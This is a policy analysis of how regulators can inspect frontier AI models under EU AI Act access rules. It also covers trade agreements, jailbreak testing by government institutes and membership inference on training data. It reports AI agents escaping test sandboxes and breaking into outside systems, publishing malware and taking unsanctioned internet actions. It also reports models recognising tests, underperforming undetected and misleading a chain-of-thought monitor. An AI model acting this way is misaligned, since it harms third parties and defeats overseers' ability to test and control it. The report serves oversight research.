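A cautious developer may be better off being ordered to hand over material than being asked informally, because companies that volunteer it can end up with less protection. Under the Commission's rules, a company that voluntarily supplies documents for a case is treated as agreeing that the accused company may get access to them on the terms described above. In the United States, most federal appeals courts hold that a company can no longer withhold its lawyers' advice from private plaintiffs once it has voluntarily shown that advice to an agency.

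No safeguard removes this objection completely, because a regulator's public finding of wrongdoing will always help someone to sue. The risk of lawsuits is a poor reason to keep a regulator from learning about the wrongdoing, but a better reason to protect candid internal warnings, since staff who expect their memos to be used in court will stop writing them.

### Users' and customers' data

A chat assistant's logs contain its customers' medical worries, unfinished contracts and source code. These customers have done nothing that calls for an investigation. A bank that uses the model may have promised its own clients that nobody outside the bank will read their messages.

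Cen and Alur point out that EU regulators must also follow data protection law, which lets them handle only personal data that is necessary and proportionate to the task. Regulators can answer many questions about safeguards with very little personal data. A table of filter scores, thresholds and outcomes can show how often a filter triggered without revealing any messages. An inspector might have to read a few hundred conversations to check whether staff handled flagged accounts properly, but the developer could remove the names first.

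It is harder to protect privacy when inspecting training data, because an inspector checking whether a developer removed personal information has to look for any that remains. Searching the data on the developer's machines at least avoids making another copy.

Live data feeds deserve the most caution. CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave developers no chance to suggest a secure method of sending the data, and the final rules still don't guarantee them that chance. A feed of totals and error rates would raise few concerns, but if the feed contained conversations, hackers could steal them from the regulator as well as from the developer.

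Confidentiality can also help an investigation. A company that builds its product on someone else's model may be the first to notice that the developer has broken the rules, but Uuk warns that the developer could punish a complaint with higher prices or worse access. He asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final rules protect confidential information in general but don't mention complainants' identities.

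### Cost and delay

A frontier developer can easily afford the fees for an audit, but the demand on its engineers' time may be a greater burden, because the people who can set up a safe way to examine the weights are often the ones who run and protect the model.

CCIA Europe argued that developers need at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, in line with EU competition cases. BSA wanted an oral hearing and an independent official to settle procedural disputes, both of which competition law provides. These requests would delay a decision on a fine by weeks or months without affecting the evaluation, so the Commission could have granted more of them with little risk to safety.

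The associations' other proposals would slow down the evaluation. BSA wants the Commission to hold a structured dialogue with the developer before every request for access. That would often save work, since the developer may already have run the test the Commission wants. But if the dialogue were compulsory, a developer with something to hide would get advance notice of the request. Uuk, by contrast, wants longer evaluations for the most capable models and a power to extend them.

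An interim order from the Commission can keep a model off the market, whereas an evaluation after release doesn't stop a company from selling it. CCIA Europe contends that the Commission's power to issue such orders is unlawful, because the AI Act provides for them against AI systems and an implementing regulation can't extend them to models. It also objects that the developer has no right to be heard first. Uuk welcomes the power as a way to act quickly against serious risks. The legal objection is serious, and a developer that receives such an order will probably challenge it in court, but the objection has no bearing on whether inspectors may look at a model.

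BSA raises a problem that the final rules don't settle. The rules let the Commission demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but developers often rent that infrastructure from a cloud company and may have no right to let inspectors in. An open-weight model may be running at thousands of unconnected companies. BSA suggests limiting the duty to infrastructure that the developer owns or controls, and letting the Commission approach the cloud company directly when it needs more access. The Commission could do this case by case, since each access decision must state its own conditions.

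### Foreign governments

Most leading models come from American companies, and governments increasingly treat these models as strategic technology. BSA warns that if the EU can demand model weights, countries with weaker security, less respect for the rule of law or hostile intentions will demand them too. A company that has refused to give its weights to any government can refuse these countries on the same grounds.

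China already makes developers explain their algorithms and training data, so governments that want this information can demand it without a European precedent. The precedent matters more in countries that haven't decided whether to demand access, where a developer will find it harder to argue that handing over weights is unthinkable. The EU could reduce the problem by always examining closed weights on the developer's premises, so that its example wouldn't be a precedent for taking copies.

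Article 78 also lets the Commission and EU governments share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. This is useful when several countries are investigating the same incident. But a developer that agreed to show something to the Commission may not have expected another government to see it, and the article doesn't require anyone to ask the developer. The Commission could exclude model weights and details of safeguard weaknesses from these exchanges.

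### Trade agreements that protect source code

Software companies have long feared that governments would demand source code as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to local competitors. Many trade agreements now forbid such demands. They vary in what they cover and, more importantly for AI, in what they let regulators do.

The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain has also joined, bars members from requiring access to source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software. The clause covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. It has no specific exception for regulators' investigations, so a government would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

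The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, protects algorithms as well as source code. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, explains in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that a regulator or court may still obtain the code for a specific investigation or proceeding if it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The group considers this exception too narrow.

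The EU has agreed to similar rules. According to the Council of the EU, it has digital trade chapters with partners including Japan, Britain and New Zealand, and has negotiated separate digital trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea. In *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) warns that the source-code bans in such agreements could obstruct enforcement of the AI Act. She doubts that the exceptions for public authorities would help much in practice.

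Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, notes that the agreement, whose text came out in February 2026, has exceptions allowing access for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement actions and court cases. She reads these exceptions as covering only cases already under way, which would leave India unable to routinely audit a lending algorithm before it reaches the market. India's agreement with Britain is less restrictive. One of its footnotes mentions "algorithmic accountability", and another specifies that the protection doesn't cover descriptions of an algorithm in other documents.

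Kushe's reading may be too strict, since "inspections" and "examinations" could well include routine checks. A regulator can also argue that asking for the code of a product already on sale isn't a condition of selling it, though this argument is weaker if the regulator can ban the product when the company refuses. The clauses probably don't protect weights, which aren't source code in the ordinary sense, and they don't stop a regulator from asking for test results or logs. An AI inspector can therefore still request most of the evidence it wants.

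Even so, they have affected legislation. In a study described in the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021), the law professor Kristina Irion warned that the EU's trade policy could limit its future rules on AI. She later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports that, according to these documents, the Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft AI Act, and that a digital trade agreement led to narrower access to source code for authorities and outside auditors. This may help explain why a national authority must try other checks before it can demand the source code of a high-risk system.

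The US government used to promote these clauses. In October 2023, during World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce, it withdrew its support for them and for rules on the free flow of data. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that US officials spoke of "massive malpractice" and "policy suicide". They worried that trade rules would constrain Congress before it had decided how to regulate technology companies. The text that most participants settled on in 2024 had no source-code clause.

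The change didn't remove the clause from the USMCA, and two years later Public Citizen was still arguing against the clause in comments for the agreement's scheduled review. Bloomberg Law's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* reports that the Trump administration refused to lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its technology rules. Exceptions for regulators in trade agreements offer no protection against that kind of pressure, because it doesn't depend on a treaty.

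The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) makes the most practical argument for leaving source-code clauses out of new trade agreements. Nobody yet knows what effective audits of complex AI systems will require, and these agreements are hard to change once signed.

### What code shows, and what black-box tests can do

BSA says that source code adds no value to an evaluation, in which case demanding it would create risk without any benefit. The claim is roughly right for evaluating what a model has learned, but source code does help in evaluating the software around the model.

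Code and design documents also record choices that can be hard to infer from outputs. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose system for ranking posts began around 2017 to give emotional reactions, such as the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An inspector who had seen this weighting in 2017 could at least have asked about it.

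But Cen and Alur also give the best scholarly argument for limiting access. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the training method, the architecture and the random numbers used to start training. An inspector who sees only the data, the training procedure or the architecture can find warning signs, but has to test the trained model to establish how it behaves. Black-box access is the least intrusive way to run those tests.

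Black-box tests work on any kind of system, and they have other practical advantages. An inspector can run them before release and on situations that haven't yet occurred, without understanding how the model works inside. They also work better on AI than on people. A hiring model can score a million applications overnight, whereas an auditor testing a company's human recruiters would have to gather them all and give them sample applications, and the recruiters could behave better than usual during the test.

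Cen and Alur overstate the case when they write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A developer can give the inspector a different version, and a model can detect a test and behave differently. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against such manipulation as an unsolved problem.

They also show how an inspector can work out whether black-box access is enough. Suppose the law allows a hiring tool to select men and women at rates that differ by at most five percentage points. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates and *η* for the permitted gap. The tool *f* complies if

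*g*(*f*) = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| − *η* ≤ 0.

Suppose the inspector tests 400 applications from each group, and the tool selects 30% of the men and 26% of the women. The measured gap is four points, but with samples this small the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about ten. Neither the inspector nor the company can then prove whether the tool complies, so the company passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it presumes the opposite. With 40,000 applications from each group and the same rates, the plausible range shrinks to between 3.4 and 4.6 points, and the tool passes under either presumption.

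Here the inspector can answer the question with queries alone, without the weights or the source code. Cen and Alur take a similar view of New York City's law on bias in hiring tools, which measures outcomes. But they accept that other questions need more access, so their argument gives little support for making black-box access the maximum.

The choice of presumption also affects how much a company wants to reveal. If the law presumes compliance, thin evidence helps the company, so it has good reason to offer as little as possible. A company that has to prove its compliance will want the inspector to see more. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to establish a breach before it can fine a developer. It can do this with enough queries when the fault is a common one, such as bias in a hiring tool, but no realistic number of queries would be enough to find a well-hidden backdoor. A developer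 whose model had such a backdoor would almost certainly pass if it had persuaded the Commission to test only through the API.

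## Whether inspection shows that safeguards work

Suppose an inspector sends a chat assistant 10,000 independently chosen requests for help with hacking, and its safeguards stop every one. If a share *p* of such requests gets through, the chance of seeing no bypass in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, the inspector can rule out any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. For large *n*, that means any *p* above about 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 10,000.

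If an AI assistant gets 10 million requests a day similar to those an inspector tests, a bypass rate of 0.03% would still allow 3,000 bypasses a day. To show that fewer than one a day gets through, the inspector would need about 30 million attempts without a failure.

The calculation also doesn't account for attackers who adapt. Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the share of their requests that get through can jump from almost none to almost all, and they can pass the jailbreak on to others.

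Testers therefore often measure how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. By the same arithmetic, if testers find none in 1,000 hours, and every hour had the same chance of success, they can conclude that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. But some testers make far more progress per hour than others. In a brief trial of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak, while Anthropic's much longer bug bounty produced none.

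OpenAI tested Astra against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On the fixed prompts, Astra without its filters refused 98.2% of severe biological requests and 91.5% of hacking requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3% and 59%. OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. In the adaptive test, attackers adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. This standard is much harder to meet, because even if attempts were independent, a model that withstood 99% of them would have only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row.

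### What government testers found

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested safeguards with much better access than most outsiders get. CAISI has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes its work with industry as voluntary. AISI's work with industry is also voluntary.

In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and continued until the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the testers had prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policies and the chains of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test others separately, and it disabled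 account bans.

The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced policies and how it trained its filters. Some faults were in the configuration, which let content get in or out of the product without triggering moderation, so a tester who examined only the filters would have missed them.

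AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This inference is reasonable, but bans were switched off during the test, so an inspector would need account records to check how quickly such flags lead to a ban and how often banned users return under another name.

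Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar access to the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model first, then refine it against stronger safeguards while watching the filters' scores. They found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one jailbreak.

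CAISI also tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. It found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, and in a shorter test it might have recorded them as harmless. After more work, it combined them with an attack on the AI itself and could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

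Most of these details come from the companies, which naturally wanted to describe a successful collaboration. AISI and NIST both referred readers to the companies' accounts.

AISI's test of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards in spring 2026 was less conclusive. In six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited answers to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI was misconfigured, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every verified severe jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns, but no independent tester has publicly confirmed that they block the one AISI found.

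A first refusal is also weak evidence that safeguards work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's tests of another system, which at first refused to explain how to make a lethal substance but gave a full recipe after thousands of automated attempts.

AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but finding them is getting harder. It measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. That is a real improvement, though several hours is still not much for a determined expert.

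The improvement also varies by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), reports that one model's safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. An inspector should therefore report a separate result for each kind of harm.

The number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard may become a worse measure of its strength as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers with such tools may need computing power more than skill.

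### What deeper access adds

| Access | What it can show about a safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That a bypass exists | Which layer failed; how rare bypasses are |
| Filters and model tested separately | Which layer stops which requests | Whether the same layers protect all customers |
| Weights and internal computations | Whether someone who alters the model can remove the safeguard | How the company runs the model |
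| Development records | Coverage, past failures and what staff did about them | Attacks that nobody has tried |

Testers with only public access can disprove a strong claim about safeguards. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. All four chatbots refused at first, but then gave information that the investigators judged viable for planning attacks. Because the tests were covert, the companies couldn't supply a specially prepared version. However, four tests are too few to estimate a failure rate.

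With more access, testers can see where an attack fails and concentrate on the weak points. Four private firms that tested Astra's safeguards learned which stage had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers could also see the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks.

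The extra access probably helped, but OpenAI's internal testers also had extensive resources. One part of their automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time just to run the model under attack. Anthropic likewise credits deeper access with helping government testers find faults. Neither company reports a comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked the access, so their reports don't show how much of the difference the access explains.

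Deep access can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is in practice. OpenAI notes that AISI found some failures that a malicious user, lacking the same tools and information, would be much less likely to find. To account for this, an inspector could try to reproduce each bypass from an ordinary account and report both results. A bypass that works only with inside information is still worth fixing, because that information can leak.

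To test safeguards stored in the weights, an inspector may need to alter the model. In October 2026, AISI assessed protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but might not survive fine-tuning. Someone who could only query the models would have seen that the filtering worked, but would have missed this weakness. It matters most when anyone can download the weights or when someone has stolen them.

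Some filters also work inside the model. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing an answer. If the classifiers detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. An inspector could test the combined safeguards from outside but would need access to the activations to study the classifiers separately.

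### What only the records show

An accurate test of a filter can still be misleading if some traffic never reaches the filter. Suppose the filter catches 99% of the harmful requests it receives but covers only 90% of the traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly, about 11% get through, compared with 1% in the test. Attackers who discover the uncovered part will send all their requests through it.

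Coverage varies between products. OpenAI's monitor for models that overstep their authority doesn't run on one of the interfaces that software developers use to reach Astra. On another interface, it can flag certain requests but can't link them into one conversation or pause that conversation automatically. OpenAI disclosed both limits. An inspector would look for undisclosed limits by comparing the routing code with the logs and checking for requests without a filter score. Deep access helped METR find gaps in coverage in its October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

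Alerts are useful only if someone acts on them. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one request in a thousand and sends the flagged conversations to staff. With 10 million requests a day, that makes 10,000 false alerts. If a reviewer can handle 200 a day, the company needs 50 reviewers for the false alerts alone. If it employs only five, an inspector can conclude without further tests that most alerts go unread. The inspector could also see this from the times at which staff opened and closed each alert.

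Inspectors can also use records to check whether the tested version is the released one. The trouble with GPT-5.5 came from a configuration problem that AISI knew about. A tester who doesn't know about such a problem might report on safeguards that the released product doesn't have. To prevent this, an inspector could compare the configuration file on the live servers with the test version's, then repeat a sample of the attacks on the public product.

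### How the 2026 incidents came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day.

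In each case, Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by Irregular, the security firm. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

If a regulator had asked Anthropic in June for a list of such incidents, the company could truthfully have said it knew of none, even though its transcripts contained the evidence. Nobody was monitoring those transcripts in real time.

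The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

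The European Commission's October request for a list of every breach of containment raises the same problem of completeness. Reading a random sample wouldn't solve it. If an inspector read 3,000 of the transcripts that the software had passed over and found no incidents, the rate among all the passed-over transcripts would be below about 1 in 1,000, which could still leave some 470,000 incidents. A better check would be to plant copies of known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, though it might still miss unfamiliar kinds of incident.

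In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

In the meantime, researchers had edited the evidence in the transcripts and rerun the models from chosen points. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems had installed it. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. An inspector with only the transcripts could have established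 what the model did, but might well have accepted the July explanation for why it did so.

Anthropic had deliberately run these tests without the filters that protect its public products. It later replayed the transcripts through several safeguards to see which would have worked. Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three original incidents, and the filter on an automatic mode of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

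Regulators could also test safeguards by replaying recorded incidents, which contain misconduct that nobody designed as a test. Replaying them puts no one at risk. The results for Fable 5's filters may overstate how well they would catch a real attacker, because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise and a real attacker would be less frank. Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions, and the filters still flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript.

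AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet after AISI had deliberately given it access. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened internet controls and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

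Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that the models might behave this badly. The company had never tested them with an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one. Other unusual combinations of conditions will remain untested, which is a good reason for inspectors to look at records of actual use as well as test scores.

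### Models that recognise a test

Language models, like Volkswagen's engine software, may recognise a test. Apollo Research found that in 22.1% of samples, GPT-5.5 wrote something that suggested at least a moderate suspicion that it was in an alignment test. The figures for pre-release versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%.

One of Apollo's tests gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, which looks like honest effort. But it showed suspicion in 52% of the samples, compared with none when the incentive was absent, and sometimes named the kind of test it was in. So Apollo couldn't easily tell whether the model would have been as honest if it had suspected nothing.

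These figures count only the suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it. A fall in these figures could therefore mean that models recognise fewer tests, or that they write down their suspicions less often.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it built a simulated version of its incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their lower rates are encouraging, but it is hard to know what they would do to a real company.

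A model may work out who is testing it. In April 2026, AISI reported on an AI agent in a sealed environment on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the people running it and reconstructed some of that person's recent research. A developer's model with the same skill could learn to behave especially well for regulators.

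This problem affects some safeguards much more than others. A simple filter scores the text it receives, so an inspector who sends the same text as an attacker should get the same score, unless the code treats the inspector's account differently. Account bans and logging also don't depend on whether the main model detects a test. Inspectors can therefore trust tests of these safeguards more than tests of the model's own behavior, which may change when it detects a test.

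Regulators can check the model itself by replaying real conversations, monitoring how it behaves with customers, and using undercover accounts. None of these methods removes all doubt.

### Safeguards that keep changing

During AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response to the tests, and AISI then tested them again. Because of these changes, a result from May described a system that no longer existed in August. A report that took two months to write could easily have been out of date when it was published.

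An inspector can keep a collection of old attacks and run them again after every change. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no material deterioration. The check takes little effort and would catch a fix that someone had accidentally undone. It reveals much less about how safeguards handle new attacks, and it becomes easier to pass if the developer trains the model on the collection. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem in its fixed tests by generating half the prompts with an attacking program that it kept out of training.

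Developers can also weaken safeguards on purpose. They have a commercial reason to do so, because strict filters annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. When SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. If biologists complain, OpenAI might raise a threshold, and the 82.9% figure would no longer apply. A regulator could require notice of such changes and repeat only the affected tests.

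### The missing pass mark

Nobody has established whether 82.9% is good enough. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety even without its filters. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests use different questions and scoring, but a company and its critics could each quote the result that suits them. OpenAI's leadership decided, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

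Tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than previous OpenAI models had. Both findings may be correct, since ordinary programming differs a lot from a hacking exercise. Even with better measurements, a regulator would have to decide which kind of failure matters more.

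China's 2024 technical requirements set a minimum refusal rate of 95%, which is very low for dangerous requests. A service that received 10 million such requests a day could answer half a million of them and still pass.

Private organisations have started to propose their own measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break each model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, but an attacker could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold under common attacks.

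These rankings are useful to a customer choosing between models, but the top-ranked model could still be too dangerous to release. A regulator's pass mark would have to specify the harm, the attacker's skill and budget, and the access that testers had. For example, it might require that a team of experts with full design documents find no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in 500 hours. It would also need a minimum for coverage, because a strong filter on only part of the traffic shouldn't pass, and a deadline for acting on alerts.

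OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into practical assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards consisting only of defences that developers already use. A company would struggle to argue that such a standard is impossible to meet when its competitors already meet it. But the standard can rise only as fast as the best developer's practice, and AISI has broken every system it has tested.

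## Whether inspection shows how training data was handled

An inspector can repeat a test of a safeguard, but a claim about training data concerns what the developer did months or years ago. By the time a regulator asks, the developer may have moved, refiltered or deleted the files. How much an inspector can find out depends heavily on what the developer kept and which question the regulator is asking.

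| Question | Best evidence | What the finished model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Collection code, download records, crawler logs | Occasionally, a long passage copied word for word |
| Did the developer have the right to use it? | Licences, contracts, receipts | Nothing |
| Did it remove personal or illegal material? | The dataset before and after filtering; filter logs | Examples of what the filter missed |
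| Did it honour opt-outs? | Dated crawler logs and blocklists, checked against the dataset | Very little |
| Did it train on users' conversations? | Users' privacy settings, matched to the training files | Very little, unless someone planted a marker beforehand |

An inspector can't tell from the dataset alone whether a company bought or pirated the works in it, because a pirated copy of a novel contains the same words as a purchased one. A receipt or download log would quickly show how the company got its copy.

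### Guessing from the model's outputs

Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a trained model whether a particular text was in its training data. It would suit regulators because it needs no access to the data. It relies on a model's tendency to predict text it has trained on slightly better than text it hasn't.

The usual measure is the loss. For a text *x* made up of *T* tokens (words or parts of words),

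*L*(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. In the simplest attack, which *Win-k* (2025) sets out, the inspector chooses a threshold *δ* and concludes that the model trained on every text with a loss below it.

A good threshold is hard to choose. A standard rental contract has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, because it resembles thousands of others, while an odd poem may keep a high loss even after training. An older method avoids this problem by training imitations of the target, called "shadow" models, some with the text and some without it, and comparing their outputs. Training dozens of imitations is feasible for a small model but impractical for one like GPT-6 Astra.

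The signal also weakens as models grow. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data and go over it fewer times, so each text leaves less of a trace.

Some attacks on large models seemed to work anyway, but researchers had often tested them by comparing texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of the field, points out that these two groups differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. An attack could succeed just by detecting mentions of recent events. In stricter tests, existing attacks did no better than random guessing on the data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

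*CheckMIABench* (2026) reports one of these stricter tests. It used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data. The researchers took each model when it was over 95% of the way through that data and compared texts it had already been trained on with texts that came next. Both groups came from the same collection, and classifiers given only the texts couldn't tell the groups apart, which confirmed that the comparison was fair. None of the attacks on the models did significantly better than chance overall, at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

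The best partial result came from the smallest model. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the texts outside the training data, one attack correctly flagged about 2.5% of the texts in it, about 2.5 times as many as guessing would. If an inspector used an attack this good on 1,000 novels, 100 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag two or three and wrongly flag nine. The attack's advantage shrank on larger models, and today's leading models are far larger than any in the test.

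*Beyond Data Privacy* finds attacks markedly more effective on the data used for fine-tuning, which is a much smaller set. That could help detect training on users' conversations, if the developer used them at that stage. Attacks also work better when researchers test a whole collection at once, because they can add up many faint signals. A newspaper could try this with its archive, but it would need similar articles that the model definitely hadn't seen, and it may have no unpublished ones. Even an article that wasn't in the training data can appear to have been if other websites quoted it. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) gives this kind of overlap between training data and other text as one reason the signals are hard to isolate.

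A more basic problem with using any of these results as proof is that an inspector cannot measure how often a method makes false accusations. That would require knowing how the same model would have scored the text if it had never trained on it, and no such model exists. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued this in their 2024 paper *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*.

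An inspector can avoid the problem by planting text in advance. They could invent 1,000 nonsense sentences, choose one at random, and type it into a chat account whose settings forbid training. When the next model comes out, they compare its loss on all 1,000. If the developer respected the setting, the chosen sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The other 999 sentences provide the fair comparison that is otherwise missing. If the chosen sentence doesn't have the lowest loss, that proves little, because a model may retain no measurable trace of text that appeared once in its training data. Repeating the sentence many times could leave a clearer trace, but the developer's software may remove the duplicates.

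### Searching the data: LAION-5B

An inspector with access to the dataset can search it directly for faults. A random sample is enough to find common ones. If one document in 10,000 contains somebody's phone number, a sample of a million documents will turn up about 100. But sampling is poor at finding rare faults, including some of the most serious.

LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.85 billion captioned image links that companies used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of the list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media.

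That is about one entry in 1.8 million. The chance that a random sample of one million entries contains none of them is

(1 − 3,226 / 5,850,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.55) ≈ 0.58.

An inspector who checked a million images would therefore have a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one problem image, they would have to check about 5.4 million, and even then they would typically find three and miss more than 3,200.

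Thiel instead searched for known abuse images by comparing hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from files. Cryptographic hashes match only if two files are identical, while perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also match if a picture has been resized or slightly altered. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a computer can check a huge collection without anyone looking at the pictures. Thiel also analysed the images themselves, which can find abuse images that aren't on any list.

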